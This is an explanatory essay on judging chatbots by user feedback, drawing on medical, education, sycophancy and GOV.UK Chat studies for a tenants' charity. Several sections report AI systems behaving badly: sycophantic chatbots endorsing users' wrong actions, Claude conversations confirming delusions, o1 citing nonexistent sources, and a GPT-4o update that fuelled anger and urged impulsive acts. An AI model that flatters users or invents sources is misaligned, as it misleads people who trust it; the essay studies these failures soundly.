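Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, so all three models are now well out of date. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Later studies partly answer this question.

If patients leave out important facts, the chatbot can ask for them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own real symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against diagnoses that participants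 reported getting from a clinician. Versions that asked the questions taught in medical school included the right diagnosis in their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that made up their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can help with missing information, and a developer can set this up through the system prompt. The tenants' chatbot could ask everyone whether they have received court papers. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. Bean's participants were bad at choosing from this sort of list, which has five possibilities, most of them wrong. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether users ended up better informed than they would have been with a search engine.

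*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests whether newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, ask key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans. However, its patients are scripted or simulated, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in Bean's experiment.

People with some training can do much better with a language model than without one. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed difficult cases. Students with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

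Two differences from Bean's experiment probably matter here. Medical students know which facts are important and can recognise a sensible suggestion. The rheumatology cases were also hard to solve without help, whereas Bean's scenarios involved common conditions that people could look up on a health website. A chatbot can help more when the alternative is poor. The charity's tenants resemble Bean's participants in what they know but, like the medical students, they may have no good website to turn to. The charity therefore can't predict from either result how its own tenants would do.

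Experiments that score users' decisions are still unusual in this field. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found ten studies of chatbots for assessing symptoms and managing self-care. The studies relied mainly on what people said about chatbots and how they said they used them.

### Experts can check, but do they?

If tenants can't judge whether an answer is right, asking the charity's housing advisers to rate the chatbot instead may not solve the problem. A small hospital study suggests that experts' satisfaction can also be a poor guide.

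In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five doctors at an Israeli hospital put questions about their own patients to GPT-4o, to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and to OpenEvidence, a chatbot made for medicine, and rated the 75 replies. They then sent in new questions and rated another 100 replies without knowing where each came from. Models wrote 75 of these, and human researchers wrote the other 25 after searching the medical literature by hand. A researcher who hadn't seen the ratings checked whether each reply's cited sources existed and were relevant.

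The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both stages. Ben Shitrit and colleagues describe the correlations between satisfaction and citation quality as weak and inconsistent. Sixty-five percent of the sources o1 cited did not exist, yet the doctors were no less satisfied with its replies. OpenEvidence cited no invented sources, but its ratings were no higher.

The doctors, who did not know who had written each reply, gave the human researchers' replies significantly higher marks for reliability, clarity and new information, but the overall scores did not differ significantly. All the sources in the human researchers' replies were real.

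The study included only five doctors, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more on the five-point scale, under their more cautious assumption about how much ratings vary. Citations are also only a proxy for valid advice, because a reply can recommend the right treatment while citing invented sources, or misread sources that it cites correctly. The study did not measure clinical accuracy or patient outcomes. It supports only the narrower conclusion that these doctors' ratings gave little sign of whether the sources were real.

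The doctors presumably knew how to look up a paper. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that they may have trusted the software too readily, or needed an answer despite limited information. An expert's rating is good evidence of accuracy only if the expert has checked the answer. Instead of asking its advisers how satisfied they are, the charity should ask them to look up the rule before they mark a reply and to write down where they found it.

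### Students who learned less without noticing

In education, a chatbot can give correct answers, please its users and help them finish the task, but still leave them worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school.

The researchers used OpenAI's API to build two maths tutors on GPT-4 that differed only in the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. GPT Base had a short prompt containing the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. GPT Tutor had a longer prompt that also contained the correct solution, common mistakes, teachers' advice on how to respond to them, and an instruction to give hints but never the full solution.

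In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems and then sat an exam on very similar ones without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or ordinary practice with textbooks and notes. The scores below are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each tutor.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without help | What students believed, compared with the control group |
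|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.4% | 32.1% | |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | No significant difference in how much they had learned or how well they had done |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | That they had done better in the exam |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% (13.7 points from a baseline of 28.4) and lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 points from a baseline of 32.1). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A developer who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tutors worked, and that GPT Tutor worked very well.

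Asking the students would not have corrected this mistake. Bastani and colleagues surveyed them straight after each exam. GPT Base students had done worse than the control group but did not report doing worse or learning less. GPT Tutor students believed they had done better, but they had not. GPT Base students were also willing to give up about two minutes more exam time than the control group in exchange for having the chatbot, and GPT Tutor students nearly four minutes more. This was rational in one respect, since a chatbot in the exam would probably have raised their marks, but it did not show whether the chatbot had helped them learn.

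The most likely explanation is that students used GPT Base to get answers without working through the problems. The most common first message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Students with GPT Base got lower practice scores on problems where its reasoning was often wrong, but they did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problems, as they might have if they had learned the faulty method. They seem to have copied the answers without learning much about the methods, whether right or wrong.

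The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage lasted. GPT-4 is also old now, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths. Greater accuracy might not help, since it would make the chatbot an even better source of answers to copy.

### A trial in which students judged correctly

A more recent experiment found the opposite effect on learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and barred the rest from using it. Everyone then took a test without help.

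Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. These are effects of being allowed to use AI, and only about 68% of the students with permission used it.

This time, the students' own views were fairly accurate. Of those who used AI, 88% said it helped with the task. Students with access to AI also estimated how much it had changed their test scores, and their average estimate was close to the measured effect. Students without access overestimated how much it would have helped.

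The two experiments differ in too many ways for any single reason to explain the contrast. The Turkish students were younger and were practising a procedure they would have to carry out themselves. The undergraduates were reading about facts and concepts, and more than half of those with access asked ChatGPT to explain things. Contractor and Reyes separated students who mainly used AI to help them understand from those who mainly had it write for them. The first group kept their test gains a week later. The second group wrote better essays at first, but lost that advantage once they had to write alone. However, students chose how to use AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

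Other recent results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports better results from a small trial of a custom GPT, in which each student prepared one case with the chatbot and one without. Students and teachers both judged the preparation to be better with the chatbot. Students rated their own understanding at 4.3 out of 5 with it and 3.9 without, and teachers gave their written work 10.3 out of 12 with it and 9.4 without. On a later test of what they remembered, the averages were 1.7 out of 2 with the chatbot and 1.5 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

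Students' beliefs about what they had learned were roughly right at an American college and wrong at a Turkish high school. A developer who knew only those beliefs could not have told the two situations apart. Both research teams found out by testing students without the chatbot. The charity can't give its tenants a test, but an adviser could assess what they say they will do next.

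## Safety: errors and harms that users do not report

A chatbot can help most of its users and badly hurt a few. Users probably wouldn't report several kinds of harm, yet developers often conclude from a lack of complaints that their chatbot has hurt nobody. That inference is good only for harms that users would probably report.

"Safe" can refer to several different things, so it helps to separate them.

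| Term | Meaning | Example from the tenants' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that could lead to harm | The out-of-date leaflet is still among the documents |
| Unsafe answer | A reply that could hurt someone who acts on it | "Two weeks' notice is enough, so you must go" |
| Incident | An event in which the chatbot caused harm or could readily have done so | A tenant starts packing, and an adviser happens to ring in time |
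| Harm | The injury or loss itself | A tenant gives up a flat she had the right to keep |
| Feeling of safety | The user's sense that she can rely on the chatbot | She is grateful for such a clear answer |

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harms and classes potential harms as hazards. A broader sense that covers both is more useful to a developer, who can learn as much from a tenant whom an adviser stopped before any harm occurred as from one whom nobody stopped.

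Any of these can occur without the others. The leaflet could sit among the documents for a year before anyone asks a question that retrieves it. A tenant could read the unsafe answer, call a solicitor, and stay in her home. Even a correct reply can lead to harm if a tenant reads only the first sentence and misses her deadline.

How safe a user feels depends on things like the chatbot's tone and the charity's name at the top of the page. This feeling is worth measuring, because a tenant who feels uneasy may not ask her question. But she would feel just as safe if the chatbot gave her the wrong notice period.

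### How a harm becomes a complaint

Scholars of law and society have long studied why injuries go unreported. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described three steps between an injury and a dispute. The injured person recognises that something has hurt her (naming), holds someone responsible (blaming), and demands a remedy (claiming). Kritzer, who built on their work to explain how lawsuits develop, says that an injury must first cross a "recognition barrier".

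A harm from a chatbot has to pass through a similar chain before it appears in the developer's feedback:

1. The harm happens.
2. The user notices it.
3. She blames the chatbot, at least in part.
4. She returns to the chatbot, or finds another way to reach its developer.
5. She reports what happened.

Losses compound from step to step. Suppose the chatbot harms 100 people, and half of those remaining drop out at each of the four later steps. Then 50 notice the harm, 25 blame the chatbot, about 12 return and about 6 report it. The developer sees only the six reports and doesn't know what share of people dropped out at each step, so the number harmed could be seven or several hundred.

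Where reporting is most likely to fail depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a man with rheumatoid arthritis asks a health chatbot how often to take methotrexate, and it tells him to take it every day. Patients take this drug once a week for arthritis, and taking it daily can kill them. Within a couple of weeks he has mouth ulcers and feels terrible, but the drug can cause both at the correct dose, so he may well blame the drug rather than the dose. If he ends up in hospital, a doctor will probably work out what went wrong, but the doctor has never used the chatbot and has no feedback button to press. If he dies, perhaps nobody will ever read the conversation. A dose that is too low is even harder to notice, because his joints go on hurting, as he expects them to.

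A missed legal deadline is easier to notice. Suppose the chatbot tells a tenant that she has 28 days to answer her court papers when she has 14, and the court decides without her. The court may even tell her that she replied too late, which would reveal the chatbot's mistake. But by then she is looking for somewhere to live, the conversation is weeks old, and complaining to a charity won't get her flat back. She might still complain, and hers is probably the most likely of these three cases to reach the developer.

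A user who receives a flattering answer may never see that anything went wrong. A tenant whose boiler has been broken for a month asks whether she is right to stop paying rent. In her city, tenants who do this can lose their homes even when the landlord is at fault. The chatbot tells her that she is standing up for herself and that anyone would do the same. She feels much better, gives the answer a thumbs-up and stops paying. When the landlord takes her to court, she blames the landlord, as the chatbot encouraged her to.

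The wrong dose and the wrong deadline leave the developer with too little feedback. Flattery is worse, because it can earn good feedback.

### Ten chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases

Unreported errors are hard to study because the developer has no record of them as errors. One solution is to check the answers independently and compare the results with what users reported. A German team did this for a group of specialised chatbots that ran on a hosted model.

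*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes ten chatbots, each for patients with a different rheumatic disease. All ten used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each retrieved passages from the current German clinical guideline for its disease and showed users its sources. The system prompt included instructions to keep to the guideline and to send patients to a professional about medication changes and urgent decisions, but no separate software enforced these instructions. Azure's filters screened for generally harmful content but not for medical mistakes, and nobody monitored the conversations for danger as they happened.

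Rheumatologists at 13 centres gave out leaflets and put up posters with links to the chatbots, which patient organisations also promoted. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the chatbots gave 6,291 answers. Users could like or dislike each answer. If they disliked it, the software prompted them to choose a reason from a list that included factual inaccuracy and unsafe content.

In June 2026 the European Alliance of Associations for Rheumatology (EULAR) publicised interim results on chatbots for patients. According to EULAR's *Digital Platforms and AI* (2026), users liked 92.9% of the answers they rated, and 58% of those who filled in a questionnaire preferred the chatbots to a general internet search. EULAR gave no figures at the time on whether the chatbots' answers were correct or safe.

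The full paper, published in October, includes those figures. Two experienced rheumatologists rated 100 randomly chosen answers, and the team used their ratings to refine the instructions for an LLM judge. The judge, a different model that ran on local computers, then scored all 6,291 answers.

| Finding | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | Users, on the 2,671 answers they rated (42.5% of the total) | 92.9% |
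| Trustworthy | 602 users who filled in the questionnaire | 67.3% agreed |
| Fully correct | LLM judge, on all 6,291 answers | 79.1% |
| Partly correct, with minor or outdated inaccuracies | LLM judge, on all 6,291 answers | 14.9% |
| Incorrect, with major errors that could cause harm | LLM judge, on all 6,291 answers | 6.0% |
| Potentially unsafe | LLM judge, on a separate safety scale | 11 answers (0.2%) |
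| Potentially unsafe, confirmed | Both rheumatologists, on those 11 answers | 1 answer |

Users liked almost every answer they rated, while the judge found some inaccuracy in about a fifth of the answers. Both results can be true, because patients, like tenants, often can't check whether an answer they like is accurate. The users and the judge also assessed different sets of answers, since users left more than half unrated.

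The reasons users gave for their dislikes suggest that they were not generally catching the errors, even though they disliked 7.1% of the answers they rated and the judge marked a similar share, 6.0%, of all answers as incorrect. Of the 190 dislikes, 125 were for an "insufficient" answer, which leaves at most 65 for everything else, including inaccuracy, danger, offensive language and repetition.

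If the judge was right and incorrect answers were as common among the rated answers as among the rest, users would have rated about 160 incorrect answers (6.0% of 2,671). Even if users gave all 65 of the remaining dislikes for real inaccuracy or danger, they would have missed at least 95 of the 160, or about three in five.

Users mostly wanted more detail. That is reasonable, but providing it could be risky because a guideline contains limited detail. Wilhelmi and colleagues found that the model sometimes answered from its general training despite its instructions. The answers they describe were clinically appropriate, but patients had no guideline passage to check them against. A developer who responded to the dislikes by encouraging longer answers might get more answers like these, along with better ratings.

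### How many of the answers were dangerous?

The study's two measures of potential harm produced very different counts. The judge marked 6.0% of answers, about 377, as incorrect, a grade its instructions defined as a major error with potential for harm. On the separate safety scale, it marked only 11 answers as potentially unsafe. The rheumatologists reviewed those 11 and agreed on one, which said that patients could have cortisone injected under the skin during a flare-up. Wilhelmi and colleagues do not report a similar review of the answers marked incorrect, so the one confirmed case is only a minimum for the number of dangerous answers.

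The judge agreed closely with the rheumatologists about safety, at 0.91 with one and 0.96 with the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence that it would have caught most of the dangerous answers, because the figures come from 100 randomly chosen answers. If unsafe answers are as rare as 11 in 6,291, a random hundred will usually contain none, and in that case a judge that called every answer safe would have done just as well.

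The team also used the same 100 answers to refine the judge's instructions and to measure its agreement with the doctors, so agreement might be lower on new answers. Reviewing the 11 flagged answers shows how many were false alarms, but not how many dangerous answers the judge missed among the other 6,280.

Wilhelmi and colleagues acknowledge that their study provides little evidence about rare, serious failures, and they call for a test on a sample with a higher share of risky answers. The charity could do this cheaply by having its housing lawyers write 50 dangerous replies, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many of the 50 the judge catches.

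### When people prefer the harmful answer

Patients who liked an incorrect answer had presumably failed to notice the error. With sycophancy, the fault may be the very thing people like.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while others used one that disapproved of those actions.

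On seven-point scales, people who had used the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong, and the results followed the same pattern. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People rated the reply lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking users whether an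 answer was fair would not have exposed the problem.

The sycophantic replies may not have done harm in the live experiment. No outsider had judged the participants' real conflicts, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. This objection is weaker for the imagined conflicts, which a crowd had judged. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect that people dislike disapproval, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships.

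Even so, a developer who used quality ratings, trust or intention to return to choose between the two versions would have chosen the sycophantic one every time.

### Ratings from real conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often conversations like these occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations and classify them by their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Letting Claude decide what to say to a partner, for example, counted as potential to distort actions.

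About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, a category that covers cases in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Milder problems were more common, especially on personal subjects. According to a chart in Anthropic's summary of the research, about 3% of conversations on legal and government matters had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with almost none in software development.

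Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions.

Ratings fell well below average when the conversation contained signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some of the users who took up conspiracy theories had ended relationships or lost money over them, and most still believed them.

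The chain from harm to complaint can explain this difference. Users who regretted a message had noticed the harm, connected it with Claude and returned to say so, whereas users with false beliefs had not noticed anything wrong. However, part of the difference comes from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of distorted actions, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people may regret following Claude's advice without returning to say so, which means their counts of actual distortion are probably too low.

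The study is observational, so it can't show that distortion raised the ratings. People who discuss their private lives with Claude at length may give higher ratings in general. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have pressed thumbs-up because of the sympathetic replies rather than the one that confirmed her delusion. People also tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the rated conversations are unrepresentative.

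Claude.ai is also a general assistant, whereas the charity's chatbot answers housing questions from a set of leaflets. Some of Claude's users asked it to confirm that they were prophets, which few tenants will do. But many tenants will ask whether their landlord is trying to drive them out, and the potentially distorted beliefs in the study were most often about what other people think or intend.

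### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Favourable ratings can hide a problem, and they can also help to create one if a developer uses them to decide how a chatbot should behave. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model reinforced users' doubts and negative emotions, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

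User feedback contributed to the failure in two ways, the first of which was through training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes.

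The second was in the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard automated tests were also generally good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

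OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with advice that people later regret, but it would help less with false beliefs if people who adopt them stay as satisfied as the Claude users did.

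The charity could make a similar mistake without training a model. It might rewrite the system prompt every month and keep whichever version gets more thumbs-up. If tenants prefer to hear that they are in the right, a year of these choices could make the chatbot steadily more agreeable without anyone intending it.

### Problems that users catch

User feedback also helped OpenAI find the GPT-4o problem, which its pre-release tests had missed. The company spent the weekend after the release monitoring early use and internal signals, including this feedback. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

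Some of the German patients apparently knew about drug approvals that were missing from a chatbot's source material. The chatbot relied on an outdated guideline and told a user that no JAK inhibitor, a type of drug that calms the immune system, was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. Wilhelmi and colleagues found a user comment that said, "Rinvoq and Xeljanz are approved for ankylosing spondylitis". Both drugs are JAK inhibitors. People who have lived with an illness for years may follow news about its treatment more closely than whoever maintains the chatbot's documents.

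Users were also a better guide than the LLM judge on at least one point. The judge rated only 21.9% of the answers as fully ready for patients to read, whereas the two rheumatologists gave that rating to 93% and 86% of the answers in their sample. In the questionnaire, 84.1% of users agreed that the answers were easy to understand. Being easy to understand isn't the same as being ready for patients to read, but the doctors' and patients' responses both suggest that the judge rated the answers too low.

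A report of harm deserves much more weight than an absence of reports. If a tenant reports that the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, the charity can search its log for everyone else who received the same answer, including users who didn't notice the error. It can then contact those who agreed to be contacted, some of whom may still have time to reply to the court.

The charity can also take reports from people who see the harm but never used the chatbot. Housing advisers at the court meet tenants who have missed their deadlines, and could ask them where they got their information. For a health chatbot, pharmacists and hospital doctors could do the same. The man who took methotrexate every day might never trace his illness to a chatbot, but a pharmacist could quickly find out by asking who had told him to take it daily.

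## What a small sample can show: who answers, margins of error and rare harms

A chatbot's developer usually gets feedback from only some users, and often from very few. A few dozen answers can settle some questions but are nearly useless for others. The British government's GOV.UK Chat is a good example because GDS, which runs it, has published its sample sizes along with its percentages.

### Three pilots of GOV.UK Chat

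GDS first tested the chatbot inside government, where colleagues tried to break it, and then with a dozen outside users. In late 2023 it invited 1,000 people to a larger pilot. They were business users whom GDS had recruited from GOV.UK, according to a team member's reply to a reader of *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024). *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that, in 157 follow-up surveys, nearly 70% of users found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. According to the UK government, under 15% disagreed that the responses were helpful, so a fair number neither agreed nor disagreed. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires and that a few answers presented invented information as fact.

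The second pilot was much bigger. In November 2024, GDS put links to the chatbot on selected business pages and let people in from a waiting list (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Markson (2024), in *DSIT ramps up GOV.UK AI Chatbot trial*, reported that there were 30 pages and a limit of 15,000 people. The third pilot ran for four weeks in 2025 inside a test version of the GOV.UK iPhone app. GDS published results from both pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

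| | 2023 pilot | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 invited | 10,136 users | 641 users |
| Questions asked | Not reported | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's GPT-4o models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Surveys analysed | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | Not reported | 73% |
| Satisfied | Just under 65% | Not reported | 64% |

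Surveys were only a small part of GDS's research. In the web pilot, it also timed 99 people on five tasks each, had 15 people keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions and watched 12 people use the chatbot. In March 2026, it quietly opened the chatbot to everyone with the app. More than 7,800 people had used it by the official launch in May, and GDS reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that it was performing as well as it had in the pilot.

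### Better answers, the same satisfaction

Between its earliest benchmark and early 2026, GDS raised the accuracy of the chatbot's answers from 76% to 90%, while satisfaction went from just under 65% to 64%. GDS's assessors are strict, and many of the answers they mark as inaccurate deal correctly with part of a question but miss the rest.

Almost everything else changed between the two surveys as well, so they are only weak evidence that users can't tell good answers from bad ones, though that would fit the results from the German rheumatology chatbots, whose users liked nearly everything. The first group were business users, and the second were iPhone owners willing to install a test app, who could ask about any government guidance. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also describes new models, a new way of splitting and ranking pages, a component that sorts questions by type, and two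 layers of safety checks. GDS does not say whether the 76% benchmark describes the version that people rated in 2023, or whether the two surveys used the same wording.

Slow replies may have cancelled out some of the gain from better answers. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in the later tests, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies. Users probably also expected more than they had in 2023, because more of them were used to good chatbots. GDS quotes Ofcom figures showing that the share of adults who use AI tools rose from 31% to 54% in a single year.

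GDS could have separated these explanations by showing the old and new answers, at the same speed, to people drawn at random from one group. Without that comparison, the flat line is little more than a reason to doubt that satisfaction tracks accuracy.

### The margin of error

There is also a simpler problem with the flat line, which is that 45 people can't locate a percentage very precisely.

It is fairly safe to infer that the 73% comes from the 45 surveys, although GDS does not state this outright. GDS attributes the figure to "a follow-up survey of GOV.UK app users" and lists 45 survey responses, covering usefulness and satisfaction, among the app pilot's methods. The arithmetic also fits, since 33 out of 45 is 73.3% and 29 out of 45 is 64.4%.

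Suppose, then, that 33 of 45 people found the chatbot useful, and pretend for now that GDS drew the 45 at random from all its users. Another random 45 would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 such surveys. A good method for percentages is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96:

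- Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.733 and n = 45, the centre is 0.715 and the half-width is 0.125, so the interval runs from about 59% to 84%. The share of users who got nothing useful from the chatbot could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to two in five. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval here, but it fails when everyone gives the same answer. If all 45 people had said yes, it would give a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval would start at 92%.

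The same calculation gives 50% to 77% for satisfaction in the app pilot, and about 57% to 72% in 2023. The change between the surveys could range from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 15. Satisfaction may have stayed flat or risen quite a lot, and 45 people are too few to show which.

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many answers, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With the web pilot's 576 surveys, a share of 73% would have had a margin of about 4 points either way. Unfortunately, GDS did not publish the corresponding share for that pilot.

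### The people who did not answer

The margin of error accounts only for chance in random sampling, and these 45 people were not chosen at random. They were the ones who answered, out of 641 who had access. The views of the other 596 are unknown.

If all the users who didn't answer found the chatbot useless, then 33 of 641 users (5%) found it useful. If they all found it useful, the figure is 629 of 641 (98%). The survey is compatible with any share between those two. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the users who didn't answer, and that assumption has to come from outside the survey data.

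The distance between these bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer, which was 93% in the app pilot and 94% in the web pilot. The web pilot's survey was nearly 13 times as large and its margin of error was less than a third as wide, but its bounds were no closer together. A developer who boasts of thousands of ratings may have the same problem.

One can narrow the range by making an assumption about the users who did not answer. Suppose the share of them who found the chatbot useful was within 20 points of the share among those who answered, which puts it between 53% and 93%. Then the true figure for all 641 was between 55% and 92%. A reader who thinks 20 points is too wide or too narrow a margin can use another number.

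It isn't obvious which way the error goes. All the pilots drew on people who had joined a waiting list or installed a test app to try a government chatbot, and these people are presumably keener on chatbots than most of the public. Those who filled in the survey may have been the keenest of them, or the ones with something to complain about. People who gave up after one bad answer had little reason to spend time on a form, and neither did people who quickly got what they wanted.

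Following up a small random sample of users who didn't respond works better than collecting more voluntary responses. If GDS had picked 60 of the 596 non-respondents at random and kept trying until all 60 answered, and 30 of them had found the chatbot useful, the estimate for all 641 users would be about 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 63%. That range is hardly more precise than the original interval, but it applies to all users rather than just those who fill in surveys.

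### Pleasing the person who asks

People who do answer may be kinder than they would be about a stranger's product. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this in an experiment in Bangalore. An interviewer showed each participant the same video clip on two identical phones and mentioned that one of them used her new video player. She asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

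Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other, and 56 correctly said that the two looked the same. The preference for the interviewer's video was strongest when a foreign researcher with a translator interviewed auto-rickshaw drivers, who chose her video by 35 to 7. It was weakest when a local researcher interviewed students at an elite institute, who chose the interviewer's video by 24 to 14. With numbers that small, the difference could be due to chance.

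The researchers then made one clip visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer said the worse clip was hers, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the better one. The gap between 27 and 19 could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that these drivers favoured the worse clip, but it shows that asking them would not have revealed which clip was better, even though the difference was clear to drivers who had no reason to please the interviewer.

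Some of these answers may have been sincere rather than polite. Participants explained their choices in detail, and one student praised the frame rate of a video that was identical to the other one. Dell and colleagues think many participants really did see a difference. If so, asking people to be honest won't help much, and the interviewers' script had already asked for an honest opinion.

All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, so one would expect a smaller effect in a survey on a phone, which has no interviewer to please. Still, *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) found that people who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard typed better and reported a better experience, and its researchers warn that even fully automated studies are vulnerable. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating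 Interactive Prototypes*, found that calling a device "new" changed people's preferences more than their performance. Everyone in the GOV.UK Chat pilots knew they were trying something new.

Nobody can use the ratio from Bangalore to correct another survey, because the effect varied so much between groups in a single city. It is more practical to avoid the bias, and Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the product and to ask for facts more than opinions. At the tenants' charity, a tenant who hopes a housing adviser will take her case is unlikely to tell that adviser that the chatbot was a waste of time. Someone from outside the charity should ask her what she did after using the chatbot.

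### Two hundred ratings from forty people

A thumbs button also makes a sample look larger than it is. Suppose the charity has 200 ratings from 40 tenants who each rated five answers. A tenant who is easily pleased tends to be pleased all five times, so her fifth rating adds less information than a first rating from somebody new.

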